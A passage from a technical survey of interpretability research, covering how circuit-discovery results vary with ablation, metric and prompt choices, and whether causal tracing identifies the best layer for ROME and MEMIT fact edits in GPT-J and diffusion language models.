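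Wu and colleagues note that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection on a prompt pair. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant while the activation changes. If m has levelled off at the clean prompt, the gradient there is close to zero, and an essential connection can get a low score. A common variant, EAP-IG, therefore averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one.

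Researchers keep the connections whose absolute scores are above a cut-off, then remove any that no longer link to the rest. They test the resulting circuit by running the model on the clean prompt while every excluded connection carries its corrupted activation. Mahale sets a required level of performance rather than a fixed number of connections, so the circuit's size depends on the measure of performance.

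### One circuit, many faithfulness values

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much the measured faithfulness of the same circuit can vary. They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that used exactly the same ablation procedure. They then retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced by hand for the indirect object task.

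Their measure was the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. A value above 100% means that the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does, and a value below 0% means that it favours the wrong name. Wang and colleagues had obtained 87% by replacing the output of components outside the circuit with its average over other prompts, while keeping each component in the circuit intact only at the token positions where it was supposed to matter. The result changed when Miller and colleagues altered the test:

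- Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave substantially higher values.
- Taking the replacement activation from one other prompt (resampling) instead of an average gave lower values, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole components.
- Keeping the circuit intact at all token positions or only at the specified ones also mattered, with lower values when the test ignored positions.

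Some combinations gave values above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating connections at specific token positions, which is closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, gave a median well above 100%.

The result also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 3.7 / 4.1, or 90%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 500%, which average 290%. Miller and colleagues found values in the tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts.

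Wu and colleagues attribute most of these extremes to division by a small number. The extremes occurred even when they built a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging scores over different prompts can't be the main cause. On one prompt about subject–verb agreement, the deviation from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with 31 connections but about 80 with a larger circuit. The worst values came from prompts on which the full model hardly showed the behaviour, and on these the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller than on other prompts. Small denominators explain much of the spread between prompts, but not the shift in the average when researchers change the ablation.

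Miller and colleagues argue that this shift occurs because the ablation partly defines the task. They tested this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, one of which outputs the share of preceding characters that are "x". One connection in that model carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Setting the connection to zero removes this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces its activation with one from another prompt, which carries the same information, so the connection is unnecessary. Three discovery methods had previously seemed to make mistakes on these models, but all three recovered the circuits perfectly when the reference circuit assumed the same ablation as the method. Two circuits found with different ablations can therefore differ and both be correct.

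### 15,840 settings on one task

Mahale took every option from a published implementation: seven discovery objectives (quantities whose gradients rank the connections), seven kinds of ablation, four corruptions, four evaluation metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts. One objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 settings, made up of 1,320 discovery runs each combined with the four metrics and three thresholds. The evaluation metric therefore affects only how many connections the circuit includes and whether any circuit reaches the threshold, not how a run ranks the connections.

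In 8,279 settings no circuit did. The rejections were very uneven.

| Evaluation metric | Settings kept | Settings discarded | Discard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 13 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 2,493 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 2,690 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 3,083 | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness usually means how much of a behaviour disappears when the circuit is ablated, and sufficiency means how much of it the circuit preserves by itself. Comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the 7,561 remaining settings instead of the planned 25%, probably because damaging a behaviour is an easier standard to meet than preserving it.

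The median pair of circuits has a Jaccard index of 0.04, which means that the two share 4% of the connections found in either. Much of this low overlap is due to differences in size. The circuits have between 10 and 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 and a circuit of 10,000 can have a Jaccard index of at most 0.001, even if the larger one contains the smaller. Given the number of circuits of each size, about 47% of all pairs could not exceed 0.04 whichever connections they contained. The median is therefore weak evidence that the settings rank connections differently.

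Mahale was mainly interested in whether a company could use such circuits in the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A fixed program therefore turned each circuit into a short statement giving the part of the model where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). If n(c) settings lead to statement c and N is the number of settings, the share of pairs with different statements is

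F = 1 − Σ n(c)[n(c) − 1] / [N(N − 1)].

F was 73.2%, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine possible statements. The most common statement described a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1% of settings), and the next most common described a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%).

These two statements contradict each other, but this may be partly because one describes the top of a ranking and the other describes the whole of a similar ranking. About 74% of the sparse circuits lie mainly in late layers, and 84% of the distributed ones lie mainly in early layers. This would happen if the highest-scoring connections were mostly in late layers and a longer list included more connections from early layers.

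Mahale then calculated how often the statements differ when both settings in a pair share one choice.

| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

Holding the evaluation metric fixed increases agreement the most, but a majority of pairs still disagree. The 59.4% figure mostly reflects comprehensiveness, because every pair counts equally and comprehensiveness supplies about 77% of the pairs that share a metric. Agreement within the other three metrics could be quite different.

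Circuit size depends mostly on the combination of ablation and corruption, which accounts for 78.8% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size, while the metric accounts for only 0.7%. Since the metric hardly affects the size of the circuits that survive, it probably affects the statements mainly by determining which discovery runs survive. Standardising the ablation to get circuits of similar size would remove little of the disagreement between statements.

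### Comparing circuits of the same size

Holding circuit size fixed lowers the disagreement to 27.5%, a much larger drop than fixing any of the seven choices. Mahale also generated random circuits of the same sizes and found that their statements differed in 67.7% of pairs, less often than those of the discovered circuits. Among pairs of equal size, however, the random circuits' statements differed more often, in 42.3% of pairs.

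| Connections | Settings | Discovered circuits: pairs that differ | Random circuits: pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 489 | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| 50 | 519 | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

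The reversal comes from the large circuits. A random circuit with at least 1,000 connections touches all 156 components, so it always leads to the same statement. This lowers the overall disagreement among random circuits. Up to 200 connections, the discovered circuits agree more often than random ones, which is evidence that the discovery methods find something real. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, they agree less often, but random circuits of that size agree automatically, so their agreement is not evidence about the model.

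The 27.5% disagreement rate among equal-sized pairs is too low for the same reason. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always led to the same statement, and they supply about 40% of these pairs. Without them, about 45% of equal-sized pairs disagree. So 73.2% overstates the instability, but differences in circuit size don't explain all of it. Even when the statement names only the layers and the circuits are the same size, 27.1% of pairs differ, which is above the 20% limit Mahale set before running the experiment.

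These results cover one task in one small model. Larger models have more layers and components, and Mahale does not predict whether that would raise or lower the disagreement. Mahale planned to repeat the analysis on Pythia-160M but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Can different circuits carry out the same mechanism?

Disagreement between circuits would matter less if they all did the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the words were in the training data. For each of four frequency ranges and a mixed control, they built three circuits per model with ACDC, a method that tests connections one at a time and drops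 those whose removal barely changes the KL divergence.

The circuits differed considerably. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency ranges had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, and even circuits from the same range reached only 0.39. Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences had any function:

- They added the connections found for only one frequency range to those common to all five conditions. Accuracy on other ranges rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the range where they had found the connections.
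- In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the connections common to all five and the full circuit.
- In the same four models, they replaced the internal state at the last token with the state from a prompt in another frequency range. The output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time.

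They also checked that their methods could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. In six of these transformers, they confirmed by ablation that different components carried out each rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the result for word frequency more convincing, because a test that always found circuits interchangeable would have missed this difference.

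The result again depended on how the circuit was tested. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept all the outgoing connections of the selected components, the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, which hid most of what was missing. Miller and colleagues had obtained higher values for the indirect object circuit by testing individual connections, so neither test is always more lenient.

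Mahale tried to rule out the possibility that the GPT-2 circuits are interchangeable by checking whether two circuits get the same prompts right. They did on 60.3% of prompts. But two circuits that are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of prompts even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p as the observed agreement and q as the agreement expected from unrelated errors,

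κ = (p − q) / (1 − q).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.015 over all pairs and between 0.016 and 0.047 within each circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

That conclusion doesn't follow for the smallest circuits. A third of the settings produced a circuit of only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time. If being right means ranking the correct name above the wrong one, they performed close to chance and had no working mechanism to compare. Many of them probably passed the threshold because removing those 10 connections damages the model, not because they can do the task on their own.

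For the largest circuits, which are about 95% accurate, kappa depends on the few prompts they get wrong. Two circuits might share a mechanism and still fail on different prompts because each lacks different minor connections. The results of Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that this can happen. In their four larger models, circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy. If their errors were unrelated, circuits this accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts, and the paper reports 78% to 93%. Kappa might therefore be close to zero for these circuits too, although the other tests point to a single mechanism. Since a kappa near zero is compatible with a shared mechanism, Mahale's functional test does not resolve the objection.

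The objection isn't proved for GPT-2 small either. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the ablation and the discovery method the same in their main comparison, whereas Mahale varied both. Changing the ablation can change which connections a circuit needs. The circuits also differed in quality. In the four larger Pythia models, ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%. Mahale used methods from the edge attribution patching family, so the poor performance of the smallest circuits isn't surprising. A more informative test would use only circuits that can do the task and check whether connections found under one setting also help a circuit found under another.

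### Choice of metric and sampling noise

Some of the disagreement could come from the sample of prompts rather than the analyst's choices. Méloux and colleagues isolated this effect with resampling tests. For GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, EAP-IG circuits from resampled prompts had an average Jaccard index of 0.67. The average was 0.88 with newly generated prompts and 0.89 with paraphrases.

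Sampling can therefore change many connections, but it hardly affects Mahale's statements. Fixing the random sample reduced disagreement among the statements by only 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the evaluation metric reduced it by 13.8. This pattern makes sense if resampling mostly swaps connections near the cut-off, which rarely moves a circuit from the early to the late layers. Using more prompts should make the list of connections more stable but would not remove the differences between metrics.

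Méloux and colleagues evaluate finished circuits by KL divergence and by circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. They report that the two measures are highly correlated in all their experiments, which suggests that a circuit that does well on one usually does well on the other. But they used the measures only to evaluate circuits, so the correlation doesn't show that using either one to set the cut-off would lead to the same circuit.

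Even when used as evaluations, circuit error and KL divergence can move in opposite directions between experiments. For GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, average circuit error improved from 11% with resampled prompts to 3% with newly generated ones, but average KL divergence worsened from 0.0000012 to 0.000047, about 38 times as high.

Two circuits with similar error rates can also contain different connections. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations of edge attribution patching on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a task in which the model has to continue a sentence with a later year. Six of the seven circuits had an error of 19% or 20%, so a researcher would have little reason to prefer one of the six based on error alone. Yet their Jaccard index with the median circuit of the group ranged from 0.086 to 1.

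Despite these differences, the circuits may share a common core. For the same task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues built 330 circuits while varying several parts of the method at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Claims about those seven have much better support than claims about any single circuit as a whole.

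### What the stabilising methods of 2026 fix

Three papers from 2026 propose ways to make the selection more consistent, each addressing a different source of variation. Wu and colleagues improve the gradient estimate with a method called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, as if the activation changed by the same amount at every step. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises by 3 while the gradient is 1, and then by 1 while the gradient is 5. EAP-IG gives 4 × 3 = 12, while CEAP gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8, which is the activation's actual contribution to the change in the score.

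Wu and colleagues proved that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the same order as patching would, and that EAP-IG sometimes doesn't. They also compared the circuits each method found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, using GPT-2 and Pythia models on three tasks. Overall, the CEAP circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits and were similarly faithful.

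Circuits found with CEAP still depend on the wording of the prompt. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. Wu and colleagues also examined models trained to have mostly zero weights, a constraint that might have forced different templates to share a circuit. The overlap between templates increased, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, so the researchers found no strong evidence that these models had merged the different circuits for a single task.

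Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, leave the discovery method as it is and run it on many random subsets of the prompts. They keep a connection only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. If each run drops every prompt with probability p, the decision to keep a connection is guaranteed to survive up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or replacements in the original set of prompts, with 99.9% confidence in their experiments. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. Protection against 59 changes at the same τ requires dropping about 99% of the prompts in each run, so it is practical only with a large set.

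On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues reached the same 100% accuracy as EAP-IG with 58% fewer connections. Their circuit contained 12.9% of all connections, or about 4,200. The guarantee covers small changes to the prompts, but not a change of metric, ablation or discovery method. If a metric consistently scores the wrong connections too highly, they will appear in nearly every subset and pass the test.

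*Beyond Patching* ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices without using corrupted prompts. Its method averages gradients over five paraphrases of each prompt, finds the directions that the gradients for different prompts have in common, and ranks components by their share in those directions. On the indirect object task, its ten highest-ranked heads are all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified, which matches EAP-IG's result. A researcher still has to choose the quantity whose gradient the method uses, such as a difference in logits or in probabilities. The paper also tests its rankings with corrupted activations, so the choice of corruption still affects the evaluation.

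None of these methods settles which metric to use. Mahale proposes reporting the disagreement instead. Researchers would list every setting they consider defensible, run them all and publish the share that leads to the most common statement. A regulator could then require a share of at least 80%, the lowest of the three levels Mahale considered. The share found here was 41.1%. This proposal would make it harder to report only a favourable setting, but the result would still depend on which settings the researcher lists. For example, leaving out just comprehensiveness would remove more than half of the 7,561 settings behind the 41.1%.

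## Choosing a layer to edit in GPT-J by causal tracing

Researchers can check whether they chose a good place to edit a model by making the same edit elsewhere. Hase and colleagues did this for hundreds of facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, to find out whether causal tracing identifies the best layer for ROME to edit.

### How ROME changes one matrix

ROME edits the second of the two matrices in an MLP block. The first matrix turns the residual stream at a token into a vector of neuron activations, and the second, W, turns those activations into the vector that the block adds to the stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory. The activations are a key k that identifies the subject, and the output Wk is a value that carries what the model knows about the subject. An edit takes three steps:

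1. Run the model on the subject's name after several short random texts and average the activations at the name's last token. This average is the key k*.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the new answer likely when the block outputs it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to the original ones, so that the Space Needle remains a tower after it moves to Paris.
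3. Replace W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*],

where C records how strongly the entries of the keys vary together in a large sample of Wikipedia text.

The new matrix maps k* exactly to v*. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction, v* − Wk*, but only by the fraction

s(k) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*].

This is why ROME's change has rank one. Suppose keys have two entries, k* = (1, 1), and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Then s is 0.2 for the key (1, 0) and 0.8 for the key (0, 1). The first entry is usually larger in ordinary text, so the formula puts most of the change on the second, which disturbs common keys less. But a similar subject with a similar key will still shift, so researchers also test an edit on neighbouring subjects.

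### From average traces to a layer

For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18, the centre of the MLP effect in their average traces. They then tried ROME at other layers and tokens. Edits generalized best to paraphrases at layer 18 and the last subject token, and they took this to confirm the tracing result.

When they tested ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts a layer's MLP weights by gradient descent, they chose layer 21 of GPT-J for unrestricted fine-tuning and layer 0 for a version that limits how far each weight can move. The best layer therefore already seemed to depend on the editing method.

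MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts at once by spreading the change over several layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 501 facts in GPT-J to choose these layers (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022). They also repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment of freezing the MLP outputs at the last subject token. Freezing made less difference after layer 8, so they chose layers 3 to 8.

MEMIT first calculates the change required in the residual stream at layer 8, then edits the six layers in ascending order. The first layer supplies a sixth of the change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recalculates the remaining change after each step because editing one layer alters the input to the next.

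Hase and colleagues count layers from one, so in their numbering MEMIT's range is layers 4 to 9 and ROME's default layer in GPT-J is layer 6. That default was also chosen from average traces.

### Scoring an edit

Let P be the probability of the new answer before the edit and P′ its probability afterwards. Hase and colleagues use three scores:

- The rewrite score is (P′ − P) / (1 − P) on the edited prompt. It measures how much of the possible increase the edit achieved.
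- The paraphrase score is the same quantity on reworded prompts, averaged over the available wordings. These prompts also begin with unrelated text, which shouldn't affect the answer.
- The neighbourhood score is 1 − |P′ − P| / max(P, 1 − P) on prompts about similar subjects that share the original true answer. It is 1 if the edit changes nothing there and 0 if it changes the probability as much as possible.

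Suppose an edit changes the Space Needle's location in GPT-J from Seattle to Paris, and "Paris" has a probability of 0.02 on every prompt before the edit. If the probability rises to 0.95 on the edited prompt, the rewrite score is 0.93 / 0.98 = 0.95. A rise to 0.60 on a paraphrase gives a paraphrase score of 0.59. If "Paris" also rises to 0.12 on a prompt about another Seattle landmark, the neighbourhood score is 0.90.

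Meng and colleagues had instead counted how often the new answer became more likely than the true one, or stayed less likely for neighbouring subjects. By that measure, ROME in GPT-J succeeded on 99.9% of edited prompts, 99.1% of paraphrases and 78.9% of neighbouring prompts. The unedited model scored 83.0% on the neighbouring prompts. This measure can hide weak edits, because an edit that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.30 and "Seattle" 0.20 would count as a complete success, although its rewrite score is only 0.29.

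### Tracing effect against rewrite score

Hase and colleagues selected 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they added noise to the subject, then restored the original activations of five adjacent MLP layers. They defined the tracing effect as the share of the correct answer's lost probability that the restoration recovered, using the token where this share was largest. They also edited each fact with ROME at layer 6 and at eight other layers from 1 to 28.

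Many of the facts had their strongest tracing effect outside MEMIT's range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME edits at layer 6 did not work better on facts with a strong tracing effect there, as they should if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at that layer was −0.13, so stronger effects went with slightly lower scores, and tracing accounted for only 1.7% of the variation. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

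They then used linear regression to predict the rewrite score over all layers. R² is the share of the variance in the score that the regression explains.

- The edit layer alone, treated as a category, gave an R² of 94.7%.
- The tracing effect alone gave 1.6%.
- Both together gave 94.8%, even though the regression allowed tracing to have a different effect in each layer.

The extra 0.1 percentage points are statistically significant, but with more than 5,000 edits even a useless improvement can be.

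This regression tests a narrower use of tracing than the one behind ROME. Once it includes the edit layer, it already accounts for each layer's average success, so tracing can add information only about differences between facts edited in the same layer. The result is strong evidence against choosing a separate layer for each fact from its own trace, but it tells us less about choosing one layer for all facts from an average trace. Layer 6 was chosen from an average trace, and edits there reached a mean rewrite score of 99%. Hase and colleagues recommend ignoring individual traces and always editing an early-to-middle layer, which is roughly what the average traces suggest.

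### Making the edit more like the trace

Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing problems, some of them closer to causal tracing.

| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original problem) | Intact | Make a chosen false answer more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Intact | Make the answer that the model gives after noise more likely |
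| Fact Erasure | Intact | Make the true answer less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Intact | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Make the true answer more likely |

They tested four methods on each problem: ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The five-layer methods could edit exactly the layers that the tracing experiment had restored. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that the edit layer explains, and the second is how many percentage points tracing adds.

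| Editing problem | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 |
| Tracing Reversal | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 |
| Fact Erasure | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 |
| Fact Amplification | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 |

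Tracing adds at most 3.2 points. It adds almost nothing for erasing a fact, whichever method is used, even though one might expect the fact's location to matter most there. Editing five layers instead of one doesn't help much either.

Fact Forcing with fine-tuning is the partial exception, because in many layers, facts with a stronger tracing effect were visibly easier to edit. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noisy subject, since changing the target answer or the direction of the edit made little difference in the other problems. But the noisy subject can't be the whole explanation, because tracing added less than one point for ROME and MEMIT, which received the same noisy input. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, since it edits a model to answer correctly when its input contains random noise.

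### The ceiling objection

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. With nearly every edit succeeding, there was too little variation for any measure to predict success well. The scores were this high partly because Hase and colleagues tuned each method at layer 6 for a high rewrite score, which they capped at 99% to limit damage to the other two scores.

The same ceiling affects the 94.7% for the edit layer. The published regression errors imply that the rewrite score has a standard deviation of about 0.32 over all edits. Each layer except the last, layer 28, averages above 0.96, so the standard deviation can be that large only if layer 28 averages close to zero. Nearly all of the 94.7% therefore comes from the difference between layer 28 and the rest.

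ROME probably fails at layer 28 because that is the last layer. ROME edits the MLP output at the last subject token, and only attention in a later layer can carry that output to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. The regression shows that the last layer is a bad place for ROME, but not that the other layers differ much.

The objection is weaker for the other methods. With one-layer fine-tuning on Error Injection, the edit layer leaves 24.4% of the variance unexplained, and tracing explains 0.2 percentage points, or less than 1% of that remainder. With ROME on Tracing Reversal, the remainder is 70.6%, and tracing explains about 2% of it. Tracing explains nearly 9% of the remainder for fine-tuning on Fact Forcing, but no other combination in the table is much above 2%.

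As a further check, the table shows the other edit scores for ROME on Error Injection. The overall score is the average of the other three.

| Score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both | Share of the remainder explained by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% | about 2% |
| Paraphrase | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% | 3.3% |
| Neighbourhood | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Overall | 62.0% | 0.3% | 62.9% | 2.4% |

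Edits in the same layer differ noticeably in overall score, and tracing predicts little of the difference. Hase and colleagues report that the typical error remaining after accounting for the layer is 0.133 for the overall score, compared with 0.073 for the rewrite score. A large unexplained share alone wouldn't show that edits vary much, because it could be a large share of a tiny variance.

R² also does not show the direction of a relationship. At most layers, facts with a stronger tracing effect had a somewhat lower overall score, so even the small gain in the table is no reason to edit where the effect is strongest. Across all problems and methods, tracing never added more than 2.7 points to R² for paraphrase scores, or more than about 2 points for neighbourhood and overall scores.

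The ceiling objection therefore weakens the most quoted figures, the correlation of −0.13 and the increase from 94.7% to 94.8%, but not the conclusion that individual traces are poor guides to editing. Some of the remaining variance may be random. For example, differences in the unrelated text before a paraphrase could change its score in ways that no property of the fact predicts. But this wouldn't make tracing any more useful for choosing a layer.

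### Other models and ways of locating facts

Hase and colleagues also checked whether the result arose because every layer carries part of a fact, so that an edit to any layer hits some of it. They repeated the regression on 74 facts whose tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers. Adding the tracing effect raised R² for ROME on Error Injection from 92.7% to 92.9%, a gain hardly larger than in the earlier regression.

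Several other changes also left the conclusion intact:

- In GPT-2 XL, tracing added at most about 2 points, again for Fact Forcing.
- With ten restored layers instead of five, the results in GPT-J were nearly identical.
- When they measured tracing only at the last subject token, where ROME makes its edit, no layer showed a positive correlation with the rewrite score.
- With unnormalised scores like those of Meng and colleagues, the correlation at layer 6 was −0.006.
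- On ZSRE, a dataset of questions instead of unfinished sentences, the edit layer explained 79.5% of the variance in the rewrite score and tracing alone explained 4.2%.

They also replaced causal tracing with a form of ablation. On a clean prompt, they set the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero in five adjacent layers and measured what share of the true answer's probability was lost. This share was also nearly uncorrelated with edit success. Scoring by removing a behaviour instead of restoring it changed which heads were selected in Pythia-410M, but here it didn't produce a score that predicted edit success.

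But the best layer could depend on how the edit was scored. Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit damages other knowledge about its subject, as when changing an island's location also makes the model describe it as a university campus. They had the unedited model write five short descriptions of each subject, then measured how much the edit raised the model's perplexity on them. Later layers generally did better on this test, while earlier layers tended to do better on the other scores. Averaging all four scores made the differences between layers smaller and moved the best range slightly towards the middle.

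### Why an edit can work in the wrong layer

Tracing shows which activations carry a fact, but not where changing the weights will best alter the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits succeed in other layers because many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to. An edit in one layer could then override what several others contribute.

Suppose layers 13 to 17 together add 4 to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit in layer 6 adds 10 to the logit of "Paris". The model will answer "Paris", even though layers 13 to 17 still raise the logit of "Seattle". ROME is well suited to overriding later layers in this way because it optimizes v* through all of them. If they raise the logit of the old answer, gradient descent can find a value strong enough to outweigh them.

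This resembles the view of Meng and colleagues that no single middle layer has a special role. If so, an average trace can identify a suitable range of layers even though the trace of a single fact doesn't show the best layer within it. But Hase and colleagues point out that later layers need the right information from earlier ones, so it would be surprising if the location of a fact didn't matter at all. They left this hypothesis for others to test.

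A single example from Benz, Stöpler and colleagues' *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for inspecting edits, fits the idea of overriding. They converted the residual stream of GPT-2 XL into token scores after each layer. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the first token related to South Africa entered the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24, 15 layers earlier, so the edit apparently didn't just replace one stored fact with another. Editing layer 7, where tracing located this fact, gave a similar result.

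Benz and colleagues also found that the layer indicated by tracing can change with the wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, tracing indicated layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third wording. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These are a few hand-picked examples, so they don't show how common such shifts are. But a ROME edit is supposed to work for every wording, and a trace that depends on the wording can't identify a single layer to edit.

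The results of Hase and colleagues don't rule out other uses of tracing. Tracing drew attention to MLP blocks and to the last subject token, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. Hase and colleagues note that this evidence is also based on averages, and that comparing individual facts would be a stronger test of whether tracing selects the right token.

### Average traces in masked diffusion models

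*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (June 2026) tested average tracing effects, which the regression in GPT-J mostly left out. It compared tracing with editing in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words. The experiment applied MEMIT edits at the last subject token, moving a four-layer window through each model, and measured efficacy, the share of edits after which the generated text contains the new answer. It then compared how the windows ranked by efficacy and by average tracing effect.

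The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers while editing continued to work well over a much broader range. A weakness of causal tracing itself is unlikely to explain the difference, because a gradient method and an ablation of the MLP blocks both gave rankings in Dream that correlated with tracing at 0.98. All three methods of locating facts were poor guides to the order of the editing results in Dream.

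The ceiling may matter here too. If many windows edit almost equally well, small differences determine their order, and the rank correlation can be low even when tracing leads to a usable window. A low correlation is therefore a reason to distrust the ranking, but it doesn't prove that the top-ranked window is bad. The correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict the result in GPT-J, because it concerns averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether the trace for an individual fact predicts how well an edit to that fact works.

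Success on paraphrases separated the layers more clearly than efficacy did. In DiffuLLaMA, another diffusion model, efficacy ranged from 0.86 to 0.96 across five windows of layers, while success on paraphrases ranged from 0.42 to 0.67. For its main experiments, the study chose layers by making trial edits on 500 facts and ranking each window on both measures. It selected layers 4 to 7 for both LLaDA and Dream, but layers 7 to 10 for Qwen2.5, the model from which Dream was built, so even closely related models can need separate tests.

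The best token to edit can also differ from the one with the strongest tracing effect. In DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model, the tracing effect was strongest at the first subject token, but edits there had an efficacy of 0.62, compared with 0.91 at the last subject token.

A well-chosen layer also doesn't guarantee a good edit. In LLaDA, efficacy fell from 0.92 for one-token answers to 0.27 for four-token answers because MEMIT had prepared each edit only for a fully masked answer, while the model fills in longer answers step by step. Including partly filled answers in the preparation raised four-token efficacy to 0.73 without changing which layers were edited. A researcher who saw only the poor result might have wrongly blamed the choice of layer.

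Many researchers still choose layers from average traces. *Moir* (2026) traces six models and edits the block of adjacent layers with the largest total effect. In Qwen3, further training to follow instructions moved the peak effect from layer 8 to layer 14, so a layer chosen for one version may not suit the other.

*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses tracing to place different parts of an edit in different layers. In GPT-J, a rule's formula and description had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while concrete instances of the rule peaked in layers 13 to 15. The method edits the two groups of layers separately. The traces alone can't justify this division, because the same edits might work as well or better in other layers. Trial edits can test whether they do. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra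 (2026) report a case in which a fixed layer chosen by trial edits clearly outperformed causal tracing.

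## Choosing an edit layer by rewrite accuracy alone

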